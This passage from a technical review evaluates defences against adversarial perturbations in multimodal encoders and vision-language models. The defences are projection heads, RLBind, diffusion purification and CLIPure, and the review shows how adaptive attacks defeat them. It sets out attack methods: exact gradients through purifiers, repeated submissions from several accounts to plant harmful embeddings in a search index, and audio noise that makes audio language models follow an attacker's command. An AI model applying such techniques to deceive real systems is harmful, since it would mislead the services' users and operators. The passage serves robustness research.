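It then trains on attacked inputs, which one of AutoAttack's methods produced in advance at 8/255. Liao and colleagues compared three losses for this second stage:

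- The L2 loss pulls the head's output for an attacked input towards its earlier output for the clean one, much as FARE does with whole encoders.
- Cross-entropy rewards the head for placing the attacked input nearest to its correct label, as in TeCoA.
- InfoNCE, a contrastive loss, pulls clean and attacked inputs of the same class together and pushes other classes away.

They also tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction to it, W = W₀ + αAB. The matrices A and B are narrow, so they contain few numbers to train. The table gives UniBind's accuracy in per cent with two of the three losses and without LoRA.

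| Input | No head: clean | No head: 8/255 | Cross-entropy: clean | Cross-entropy: 8/255 | InfoNCE: clean | InfoNCE: 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 82.9 | 0.3 | 63.8 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 5.3 |
| Sounds | 70.6 | 1.5 | 40.1 | 48.3 | 63.5 | 15.1 |
| Thermal images | 72.9 | 0.2 | 74.5 | 98.6 | 83.5 | 17.6 |
| Video | 34.7 | 13.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| Point clouds | 71.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 | 61.5 | 49.6 | 34.8 |
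| Event-camera data | 12.7 | 2.7 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 15.5 | 10.1 |

Liao and colleagues consider cross-entropy the best compromise, but several of the cross-entropy results couldn't come from a proper attack on the defended system. An attacker can always leave the input unaltered, so accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, and raising the attack's bound can't increase it. Accuracy on thermal images nevertheless rises from 74.5% without an attack to 93.0% at 2/255, 97.6% at 4/255 and 98.6% at 8/255.

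The most likely explanation is that Liao and colleagues built the test attacks against UniBind without the head. With only two labels, if an attack reliably makes UniBind wrong, the other label is right. UniBind alone scores 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% at the three bounds, so reversing all its answers would score 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%, close to the head's results. The head seems to have learned to recognise traces of the attack and reverse the label. On ImageNet, ruling out one wrong label still leaves 999 others, and accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 0.3% to 4.7%.

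An attacker who knows about the head can include it in the gradient calculation. The frozen encoder also limits what any head could do. Suppose the attacker alters a recording x of a dog until its embedding nearly coincides with that of an ordinary recording x′ of a concert:

$$\phi(x+\delta)\approx\phi(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad h(\phi(x+\delta))\approx h(\phi(x'))$$

The head then has to treat both recordings alike. Such an attack is probably feasible. Zhang and colleagues raised the average cosine similarity between altered sounds and their target labels in ImageBind to 0.78, compared with 0.11 between sounds and their true labels. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen encoder may not be enough if an attack corrupts the embedding badly.

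The heads can also reduce clean accuracy. The cross-entropy head lowered it by 19 percentage points on photographs, 31 on sounds and 41 on point clouds. It raised clean accuracy by 28 points on video, probably because it had trained on labelled clips from the same collection. The InfoNCE head caused almost no loss on photographs and a 7-point loss on sounds. Adding LoRA to the cross-entropy head restored clean accuracy on sounds to 70.5%, but accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.3% to 2.3%.

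### RLBind

*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) fine-tunes LanguageBind's encoders but leaves the text encoder fixed. The first stage trains the image, sound, thermal and video encoders with the FARE loss, which pulls the embedding of an attacked input back to the clean input's original embedding.

Stage two uses labels to restore the match with text. Let s_c(x) be the dot product between the embedding of x and the text embedding of class c. For a clean input x, its attacked version x′ and the correct class t, the loss is

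$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(x,t)+L_{\text{CE}}(x',t)+\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(s_c(x)-s_c(x')\big)^2$$

The two cross-entropy terms reward correct labels for the clean and attacked inputs. The last term keeps the attacked input's match with each of the C class texts close to the clean input's, and λ sets this term's weight. The table gives accuracy in per cent for encoders that Lu trained at 2/255 or 4/255 using LoRA.

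| Input and attack | LanguageBind | Stage one, 2/255 | Stage two, 2/255 | Stage one, 4/255 | Stage two, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, clean | 74.1 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 9.1 | 42.5 | 56.8 | 38.1 | 51.6 |
| Photographs, 4/255 | 2.8 | 15.7 | 28.5 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Sounds, clean | 94.8 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| Sounds, 2/255 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
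| Sounds, 4/255 | 14.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Thermal images, clean | 81.7 | 68.6 | 90.0 | 62.5 | 85.0 |
| Thermal images, 2/255 | 23.9 | 48.7 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
| Thermal images, 4/255 | 21.2 | 48.4 | 90.0 | 48.8 | 85.0 |
| Video, clean | 42.7 | 39.6 | 45.3 | 32.1 | 51.6 |
| Video, 2/255 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 39.0 |
| Video, 4/255 | 0.1 | 12.4 | 24.7 | 23.8 | 32.6 |

Stage one has only the original embeddings as a guide, including those that lead to wrong labels. Stage two gets new information from labelled examples in the same collection as the test, so it can also correct LanguageBind's own mistakes and raise both clean and robust accuracy.

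Lu's comparison of losses for photographs supports this explanation. After stage one at 2/255, training on labels for clean images alone raised clean accuracy to 79.8%, but accuracy under attack at 2/255 was only 26.7%. Adding labels for attacked images changed these figures to 74.8% and 56.1%, and adding the matching term as well brought them to 75.4% and 56.8%. Nearly all the gain in accuracy under attack came from ordinary adversarial training with labels. The matching term, which Lu calls pivotal, added less than one point here and at most about two in the 4/255 version.

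Lu also says stage two restores generalisation, but tested each encoder only on the dataset it was trained on. TeCoA, which also trains on labels, made gains on ImageNet but lost clean accuracy on other datasets, so Lu's encoders may also do worse on data they weren't trained on.

The thermal results are especially weak evidence. Lu tested stage two on only 20 images, ten from each of two classes. An accuracy of 90% therefore means 18 correct classifications, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Stage one was tested on the full set, so the apparent increase from about 49% to 90% is hard to interpret.

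For sound, a fifth of ESC-50 is 400 recordings, only eight per class, so both stages probably used the same test set. At 4/255, the two stages together raised the number of correct labels from 57 to 72. Training at the larger bound didn't help, perhaps because one pass through 1,600 recordings is too little for adversarial training.

Using LoRA saved computation but made the encoder much less robust than full fine-tuning did. When Lu fine-tuned all the image encoder's weights at 4/255, accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 49.1% after stage one alone, compared with 33.0% for the LoRA version after both stages. Stage two raised the fully fine-tuned encoder's accuracy under attack to 57.5%, with a clean accuracy of 83.2%.

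RLBind needs much more computation than the projection heads. Each full set of RLBind experiments took Lu about three days on eight virtual GPUs. Liao and colleagues trained most heads in under three hours on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, and the video heads in about 16 hours. RLBind's extra computation goes into changing the encoder itself, so the attacker can't exploit a weak, frozen encoder behind the defence.

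Lu's accuracies also never rise as the bound increases, which is the expected pattern. However, the only attack tested was APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and is one component of AutoAttack. At 4/255, undefended LanguageBind still labelled 14.3% of sounds correctly under APGD, but only 4.1% under the full AutoAttack used by Liao and colleagues. The test samples differ, but the gap suggests that a stronger attack would also lower RLBind's 18%. No known study from 2026 has extended either defence or repeated its tests with a stronger adaptive attack.

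### What a perturbation bound means for sound

A pixel bound of 8/255 always means eight brightness levels. Sound has no direct equivalent, because how audible a change is depends on how loud the recording is at that moment. Suppose an attacker may change each point of a sound wave by 0.031, or 8/255, on a scale from −1 to 1. Comparing the amplitude a of the recording with that of the perturbation gives

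$$20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{0.5}{0.031}\right)\approx 24\text{ dB},\qquad 20\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{0.01}{0.031}\right)\approx -10\text{ dB}$$

for a loud passage with a = 0.5 and a quiet one with a = 0.01. In the loud passage the perturbation is 24 decibels weaker than the recording, while in the quiet one it is 10 decibels stronger.

An 8/255 bound on a spectrogram has no fixed meaning in decibels unless the study gives the scale, because spectrogram values are usually loudness levels on a logarithmic scale and are often rescaled before they reach the encoder. The attacker also has to turn the altered spectrogram back into a sound file, and not every altered spectrogram corresponds exactly to a real sound.

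Zhang and colleagues bounded the size of changes to the spectrogram for ImageBind and to the sound wave for AudioCLIP. Liao and colleagues reshaped sounds into the encoder's input format and applied the same bounds as for images (2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), without stating the scale. Lu also applied the image bounds to sound but did not define what they limit. RLBind's audio encoder has the architecture of an image network, so the bound presumably applies to a spectrogram. The sound results of the two defences therefore can't be compared reliably with each other or with those of Zhang and colleagues' illusions.

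Perturbation limits for attacks on sound waves can be numerically far larger. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) allowed changes of 0.3 to 1.0 when attacking VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. They trained one perturbation for all recordings and left the pictures unaltered. Attacking only the audio encoder made the model wrong on 89% of the multiple-choice questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 10% when the attack targeted the model's answers directly.

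Hussain and colleagues describe the distortion from the encoder attack as low, based partly on a comparison of spectrograms. But they measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.77 decibels, which means the added noise had about 1.5 times the power of the recording, enough for most listeners to notice. Other attacks may sound natural despite large changes to the waveform. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes one that imitates the echo of a room. Limits on how much each value in the waveform can change don't capture this kind of attack well.

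### What the classification tests say about illusions

Both defence studies count any wrong label as a successful attack, although AutoAttack includes some targeted methods. Causing any wrong label is easier than reaching an illusion's single target. If a sound keeps its correct label under the strongest possible attack within ε, no illusion within ε can give it another label from the same list. If APGD had found every possible error, RLBind's 41% accuracy on sounds at 2/255 would mean that illusions of that size could change the label of at most 59% of the recordings.

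This reasoning applies only to the labels in the test. ESC-50 has 50 labels, while a search engine may compare a sound with thousands of captions. An altered recording can stay closer to "dog" than to the other 49 labels and still end up next to a caption outside the list. Stage two of RLBind trains only against the listed classes. The FARE loss in stage one limits how far the embedding moves relative to every text, so it suits search better even though its accuracy is lower.

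Encoders for sound and thermal images also have less room for error. In ImageBind, an unrelated label matches as well as a true one once the input's embedding turns by about 11.6° for photographs, 5.6° for sounds and 1.3° for thermal images. The angles for sounds and thermal images are smaller because their true and unrelated pairs are so close together. Zhang and colleagues' illusions already succeeded against the undefended thermal encoder for 87% of images at a bound of 4/255, the largest in Lu's tests.

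Targeted attacks through an audio encoder also work on systems that produce text. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports that adding a single noise signal, reusable across speakers, made these systems respond as if they had heard the attacker's chosen command. Neither RLBind nor the projection heads have been tested against this kind of attack.

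## 2022–2026: Diffusion purification and its tests under adaptive attack

Robust encoders need separate training for each kind of input. Purification leaves the encoder unchanged and regenerates the input before encoding it. Early purifiers such as Defense-GAN used generators that worked best on simple pictures like handwritten digits. Diffusion models, which power image generators such as Stable Diffusion, can redraw detailed photographs, and many researchers have used them as purifiers since 2022. The first such defence seemed to beat the best adversarially trained classifiers. Better attacks then reduced its accuracy from 71% to below 50%, and to 17% when the attacker had ten tries. Newer versions for vision-language models have not yet been tested against attacks of that strength.

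### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images. It can create a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, start partway through this process. Their method, DiffPure, adds a limited amount of noise to the attacked image x_a and then lets the diffusion model remove it step by step. The noised image is

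$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z,\qquad \alpha=\exp\!\left(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and β is the rate at which noise enters. The defender chooses the stopping point t* between 0 and 1, and this choice determines α, the share of the image's variance that remains.

Diffusion models usually put brightness on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 16/255, the usual bound for illusions, is therefore a change of 0.125. If the defender keeps 90% of the variance, the perturbation shrinks slightly and the added noise is much larger:

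$$\sqrt{0.9}\times0.125\approx0.12,\qquad \sqrt{1-0.9}\approx0.32$$

With a common noise schedule, in which β rises steadily from 0.1 to 20, α falls to 0.9 at about t* = 0.1. Nie and colleagues used this t* in their main test on CIFAR-10.

The noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel, but not across the whole image. In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of 0.12 in each of the 150,528 values has a Euclidean length of about 46. The noise's component along that pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The pattern therefore remains in the noisy image, and whether it disappears depends on how the network fills in the detail.

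If too little noise is added, the network changes little and the perturbation survives, but too much noise erases the content and the network may draw something else. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy under attack first rose and then fell as t* increased, while clean accuracy only fell. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.0% at t* = 0.075 and 89.0% at t* = 0.1. A defender also has to choose t* without knowing which attack will come, and the best value was 0.075 for pixel changes of up to 8/255 but 0.15 for images that the attacker had slightly warped.

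Nie and colleagues also proved a limit on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. For an attack δ, and with high probability,

$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+A\sqrt{\tfrac1\alpha-1}+B\ln\tfrac1\alpha$$

where A and B are positive constants that don't depend on t*. The last two terms grow with the amount of noise, which fits the trade-off. But the limit is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so the proof does not show that purification brings an image any closer to the original.

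### How the first accuracy figures fell

In the first tests, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier with the same network design and no extra training data reached 65.2%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept between 40.9% and 44.4%, depending on the network. It was also more accurate against unfamiliar attacks, classifying 55.0% of warped images correctly, compared with 4.8% for a classifier trained on pixel-bounded attacks.

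Nie and colleagues attacked the complete defence, averaging each gradient over 20 random runs. Computing an exact gradient in the usual way requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. They instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the gradient and needs the same memory for any number of steps. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

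In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed gradients directly through a shorter "surrogate" process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps, instead of using the adjoint method. Under projected gradient descent, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with surrogate gradients. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.6%, but AutoAttack's developers warn that it may not suit randomised defences.

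Another purifier, GDMP, lost even more accuracy. It works like DiffPure but uses the attacked image to guide the denoising, so that the result stays similar to that image (*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics*, 2023). Its accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% when Lee and Kim used surrogate gradients.

Other researchers found ways to compute the gradient through every step. *DiffAttack* (2023) processes the denoising in segments to save memory and adds an objective that pushes intermediate images away from their normal denoising path. *ADBM* (2024) uses checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. It measured 45.8% for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, close to Lee and Kim's result.

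*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in every earlier checkpointing implementation it examined. In some, a rounding error made the denoising network run at slightly different time steps when computing the gradient than when computing the image. None included the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance in methods such as GDMP.

This last omission matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates the whole image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was about 92%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and reduced this to less than 28%, even when the system took a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

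The table shows DiffPure's results in these tests on CIFAR-10. The bound is 8/255 in every row except the last, where the attack has a perceptual limit. The classifiers differ slightly between rows.

| Evaluation | Attack | How the system decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | One purification | 63.6% |
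| Lee and Kim | Projected gradient descent, surrogate gradients | One purification | 46.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | One purification | 48.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Attacker needs one success in ten | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority vote of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack | Majority vote of 128 | 2.7–3.1% |

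Three groups, each computing the gradient in a different way, measured DiffPure's accuracy at 46–48% for a single purification, well below the 65.2% of the adversarially trained classifier it had seemed to beat. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original gains as overestimated.

### Why an attacker can steer the denoiser

Kassis and colleagues dispute the usual argument for diffusion purification, that the model's output always resembles clean training images, whatever the input. They argue that the denoiser is itself a neural network with exploitable weaknesses. Although its weights stay fixed, a suitable perturbation can steer each denoising step towards an image that the classifier will mislabel. An attacker with accurate gradients finds such perturbations with an ordinary attack on the whole system.

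The same approach would work for illusions. If P is the purifier and ω stands for its random choices, an attacker who wants an image to match the text y solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_\omega\Big[\cos\big(\theta_{\text{image}}(P(x+\delta;\omega)),\ \theta_{\text{text}}(y)\big)\Big]$$

For a hub, the mean query embedding c replaces the text embedding. The classifier tests above don't show how high this cosine could rise, because any wrong label counted as a success. They also used smaller perturbation bounds, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, than the 16/255 usual for illusions. Later studies have tested diffusion purifiers directly on illusions, regenerating each image several times.

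### Repeated attempts against a random defence

DiffPure draws new noise each time, so the same attacked image may fail once and succeed the next time. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An image that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 99.5% chance in fifty. A test that purifies each final image only once does not measure this risk.

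In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticised evaluations for this reason and also questioned how attackers handle the randomness. Different purifications may require different changes to the image, which makes EOT's averaged gradient a poor guide. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to defeat. According to the figures Kassis and colleagues quote, it left DiffPure with 22.7% accuracy when one success in ten was enough.

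With their corrected gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to 17.2% using standard AutoAttack and 10.2% using their own version of DiffHammer. They attributed the difference to random variation, although it equals 18 of the 256 test images. Under majority voting, the two attacks differed by only three images. The objective from *DiffAttack* did not help on ImageNet, where it left 42.2% accuracy under majority voting, compared with 32.8% for the standard attack on the same network.

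Whether an attacker gets ten attempts depends on the service. A login system can block someone after a few failures, but a search engine that accepts uploads from anyone is more exposed. The attacker can submit the same hub from several accounts and needs only one copy to enter the index with a harmful embedding. That copy stays in the index because the engine purifies gallery images only on arrival. The engine could stop exact repeats by storing the first result for each file, but the attacker can change a single pixel to create a new file.

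### Smooth changes instead of pixel noise

Standard attacks change each pixel separately, so the perturbation often looks like fine grain, which diffusion noise hides well. Kassis and colleagues also built a low-frequency attack that spreads changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It learns a separate small blurring filter for each pixel and a direct change to the image. Instead of an ε limit, it uses LPIPS, which compares neural network features to estimate how different two images appear. The attack discards any result with an LPIPS distance above 0.05, because earlier work had found differences at that threshold hard for people to notice.

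This attack left DiffPure with 0% accuracy on all three ImageNet classifiers and about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with majority voting. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure had only 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A smooth change may alter some pixels by much more than 8/255, so these results can't be compared directly with those at that bound, though a real attacker has no reason to stay within it.

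*TARO* (2026) confirms part of this result. In its tests on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency attack reduced the accuracy of a newer version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser to 0%. TARO, a purifier that optimises the image using a diffusion model, kept substantially more accuracy. Because this test comes from the study that introduced TARO, DiffPure's history is a reason to wait for an independent attack before relying on TARO.

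### DiffCAP

DiffPure uses the same amount of noise for every image. DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed for vision-language models, sets the amount separately for each image:

1. Encode the image with CLIP.
2. Add a small amount of noise and encode the result.
3. Compare this embedding with the previous one. If their cosine similarity is below 0.96, return to Step 2.
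4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model and pass the image on.

The reasoning is that an adversarial embedding depends on a fragile pattern and shifts quickly as noise is added, while after enough noise, embeddings change little from step to step. To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups had similar scores. Other samples of images gave almost the same threshold. DiffCAP usually stops adding noise well before DiffPure would, which saves time and preserves more detail.

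The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5. Caption scores are CIDEr, and scores on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, are percentage accuracies. The version of FARE tested was trained at 4/255. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression.

| Defence | Captions: clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 | TextVQA: clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
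| FARE | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | not tested | 27.6 | 10.9 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 | 106.4 | 77.2 | 5.0 | 34.6 | 21.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

DiffCAP does very well here, but the attacks are oblivious to the purifiers. FARE's scores are so low that the attacker probably used FARE's own weights, which would tilt the comparison in the purifiers' favour. For attacks above 4/255, Fu and colleagues also set a minimum amount of noise. A defender could apply that minimum to every input, but the clean results in the table may not reflect the resulting loss of performance.

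Purification lowers clean accuracy more on tasks that need fine detail. On TextVQA, DiffCAP lowered it from 37.1% to 28.3%, and DiffPure lowered it to 20.9%. Losses would probably be similar for a search engine for screenshots, signs or scanned pages. Zero-shot classification with CLIP lost much less accuracy. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, clean accuracy was 87.2% with DiffCAP and 87.9% without a defence. Under an oblivious attack at 4/255, accuracy with DiffCAP was 81.1%.

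Purification also moves the embedding. Fu and colleagues purified images attacked at 4/255 and measured their CLIP similarity to the clean originals, which averaged 0.88–0.93 with DiffCAP and 0.84–0.87 with DiffPure. A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to an angle of about 22°. The shift has no chosen target, so it does not necessarily bring an image close to a wrong text, but it could reorder search results that have similar scores.

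In another test, which resembles an illusion, the attacker used public CLIP encoders to alter images so that MiniGPT-4 would describe a chosen scene. On average, the attack raised the similarity between the model's answer and the target text from 0.42 to 0.73, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.47. This attack didn't take DiffCAP into account either.

### How thorough the adaptive test of DiffCAP was

Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack at 8/255 on 100 images per dataset. The attack used BPDA, running the real purifier to compute the output but calculating the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. It took 50 steps and averaged each gradient over three random runs. LLaVA's caption score on MS COCO fell only from 122.2 to 114.9. The largest drop from an undefended model's score on clean images was 15.2 points, on TextVQA, but DiffCAP caused 11.8 of those points even without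 an attack.

This test is too weak to show that DiffCAP resists an informed attacker. A denoising network has a usable gradient, so the attack did not need BPDA. Lee and Kim measured 81.5% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, but 46.8% when they computed gradients through the denoising. With majority voting, Kassis and colleagues measured 72.3% under BPDA and 39.5% with exact gradients. A similar drop for DiffCAP would change the conclusion.

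The attack also averaged over few random runs, whereas Nie and colleagues used 20 and Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. Averaging should strengthen an attack and so lower the score, but the score was higher with averaging in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. With only 100 images, chance could explain some of this, but the result suggests the attack had not reached full strength. Fu and colleagues kept the test small to limit computing time. They do not report whether more steps would have lowered the scores, or how often an adversarial image succeeds over several purifications.

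DiffCAP's stopping rule could be a further weakness. An attacker could optimise an image so that its false embedding stays stable under a little noise. DiffCAP would then stop early and leave much of the perturbation in place. BPDA uses the real stopping rule when it computes the output, but the attacker can't learn from its approximate gradient how to trigger the rule sooner. A better test would include the similarity between successive noisy embeddings in the attack's objective.

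Fu and colleagues give a proof that enough noise restores the original label, but it covers only very small perturbations at the noise levels in use. It relies on a result from randomised smoothing, which requires

$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here σ is the noise level relative to the image, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct label and its nearest rival when the image is noisy. At t* = 0.075, a DiffPure setting that adds more noise than DiffCAP usually does, σ is about 0.26. Even with p₁ = 0.999 and p₂ = 0.001, the right-hand side is only 0.8. On the same scale, a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 image by 2/255 has a length of 6.1.

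### CoDefend

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains its purifier on pairs of attacked and clean images. The purifier is a fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that edits images according to written instructions. Its instruction is to remove adversarial noise and preserve the original details. A language model then writes a short prefix for the user's question, meant to make the vision-language model's answer more reliable. The prefix can't help a search engine that only compares embeddings, because such an engine doesn't send a question to a language model.

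Zhu and colleagues tested captioning and question answering with BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. When the purifier was trained and tested on images from the same attacks, no targeted attack succeeded against it. DiffPure also stopped all of them, but the models performed less well afterwards. Under one attack, BLIP-2's question-answering accuracy was 31% without a defence, 47% with DiffPure, 63% with the new purifier and 66% with the new purifier and the prefix together. The percentages imply only 18 to 32 images per test. An attack that fails on all 32 images could still plausibly have a true success rate as high as 9%.

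In a larger test, the purifier was trained on a single targeted attack and then tested on others. It still stopped every targeted attack, but the prefix became less useful. Against two untargeted attacks on BLIP, question-answering accuracy was 59% and 64% with the purifier alone. Adding the prefix lowered accuracy to 50% and 56%, no better than using no defense.

CoDefend preserved captions of clean images better than DiffPure did. Similarity scores for LLaVA's captions fell from 95.1 to 91.1 with CoDefend and to 79.5 with DiffPure. However, Zhu and colleagues don't give a numerical perturbation bound or measure the delay from purification, which they acknowledge is not negligible. They also built every attack against the vision-language models alone, so the 0% success rates apply only to attacks that don't account for the purifier. An attacker could compute gradients through the fine-tuned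 diffusion model, as others did with DiffPure.

### Audio

AudioPure applies DiffPure's idea to sound by replacing the image diffusion model with one that works on the sound wave. The noise must be much smaller than for images. For a recording with a typical amplitude of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the image setting of α = 0.9 would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, about 10 decibels louder than the recording. A standard deviation of about 0.013, roughly 18 decibels quieter than the recording, would be enough to exceed a perturbation of 0.005 by the same factor as in the image example.

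Kassis and colleagues expect audio purifiers to share DiffPure's weakness because their argument and gradient method depend on the denoising process, not the kind of input. However, they tested only images, and their low-frequency attack would need different filters for sound. No known study has measured how well an audio purifier protects ImageBind or AudioCLIP against illusions when the attacker includes the purifier in the attack.

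### The time needed to index a collection

DiffCAP took an average of 1.1 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, and DiffPure took 2.3 seconds. At exactly one second per image, purifying a collection of a million images on one processor takes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{s}}{86{,}400\ \text{s per day}}\approx11.6\ \text{days}$$

At the measured speeds, purifying the collection would take 12.7 days with DiffCAP and 26.6 days with DiffPure. Encoding it without purification would take less than two hours, since CLIP needed only about 6 milliseconds per image in the same study. Purifying each image ten times, as in the majority vote that Kassis and colleagues tested, would take 116 days at one second per purification.

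A large search engine can divide this work among many processors and has to do it only once for each image, unless it changes the purifier. At one second per image, it would need 12 processors running continuously to purify a million new uploads a day. Purifying an image query would add a second to the user's wait.

Using fewer denoising steps saves time but may reduce accuracy. In *ADBM*'s tests, reducing DiffPure's 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 41.0%. With a sampler that adds no new noise during denoising, 10 steps gave 92.2% clean accuracy and the same 41.0% under attack.

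## 2025–2026: Correcting the embedding when an input arrives

Purifying an image with a diffusion model can take a second or more, partly because the model has to regenerate about 150,000 pixel values, while an embedding has at most about a thousand numbers. Since 2025, several defences have therefore tried to repair the embedding, or to change the pixels slightly using only the encoder as a guide. They don't change the encoder's weights, and some add only milliseconds per image. Their first results looked far better than those of robust encoders, but those results were measured against attacks that ignored the correction or computed its gradient wrongly.

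### CLIPure

CLIPure, from February 2025, applies purification to CLIP's latent space, the space of its embeddings. Its designers describe the attack and the purification as two random processes, and call purification risky if it differs much from the attack run in reverse. For a short process of duration Δt with noise level σ, they derive the risk

$$R=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2\Delta t\,\|\nabla\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\|^2\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{adv}}\,\|\,p_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

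where p is the likelihood of an input and KL measures how much the distributions of attacked and clean inputs differ. The risk is low if the likelihood changes smoothly and if attacked inputs are easy to tell from clean ones. Attacked pixels look almost like clean pixels, but the embeddings differ a lot. The designers measured a KL value several orders of magnitude larger in CLIP's latent space than in pixel space. They measured it on existing attacks, however, and a new attack can be designed to reduce it.

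To correct an embedding z, CLIPure needs an estimate of how likely z is. It has two versions:

- CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion prior of DALL-E 2, an image generator. This network has learned to produce CLIP image embeddings from text embeddings. CLIPure-Diff adds random noise e to z and asks the network to predict that noise, given a generic caption such as "a photo of a" with no object named. The smaller the error, the more likely the embedding: log p(z) ≈ −E‖ê − e‖² plus a constant, where ê is the prediction.
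- CLIPure-Cos uses no generative model. It takes the cosine similarity between z and the embedding b of the generic caption as a stand-in for the log-likelihood.

CLIPure then raises the likelihood in ten steps:

1. Split z into its length r and its direction u, which has length 1.
2. Estimate log p(z) and compute how it changes with u.
3. Move the direction by a step of size η = 30 and restore the length factor:

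$$u\leftarrow u+\eta\,\frac{\partial\log p(z)}{\partial u},\qquad z\leftarrow r\,u$$

4. Repeat from Step 1, or compare the final z with the label texts.

Updating only the embedding's direction matters because CLIP's comparisons don't depend on a vector's length. Updating the whole vector instead made it hard to get more than 10% accuracy under attack on ImageNet.

The table shows the original results, in per cent, with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. The attacks were the strongest gradient-based parts of AutoAttack. The two fine-tuned encoders, TeCoA and FARE, were trained at 4/255.

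| System | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 4/255 | 13 other datasets: clean | 13 other datasets: 4/255 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.36 ms |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 | as CLIP |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 | as CLIP |
| CLIPure-Diff | 73.1 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 63.3 | 10 ms |
| CLIPure-Cos | 76.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 67.4 | 0.41 ms |

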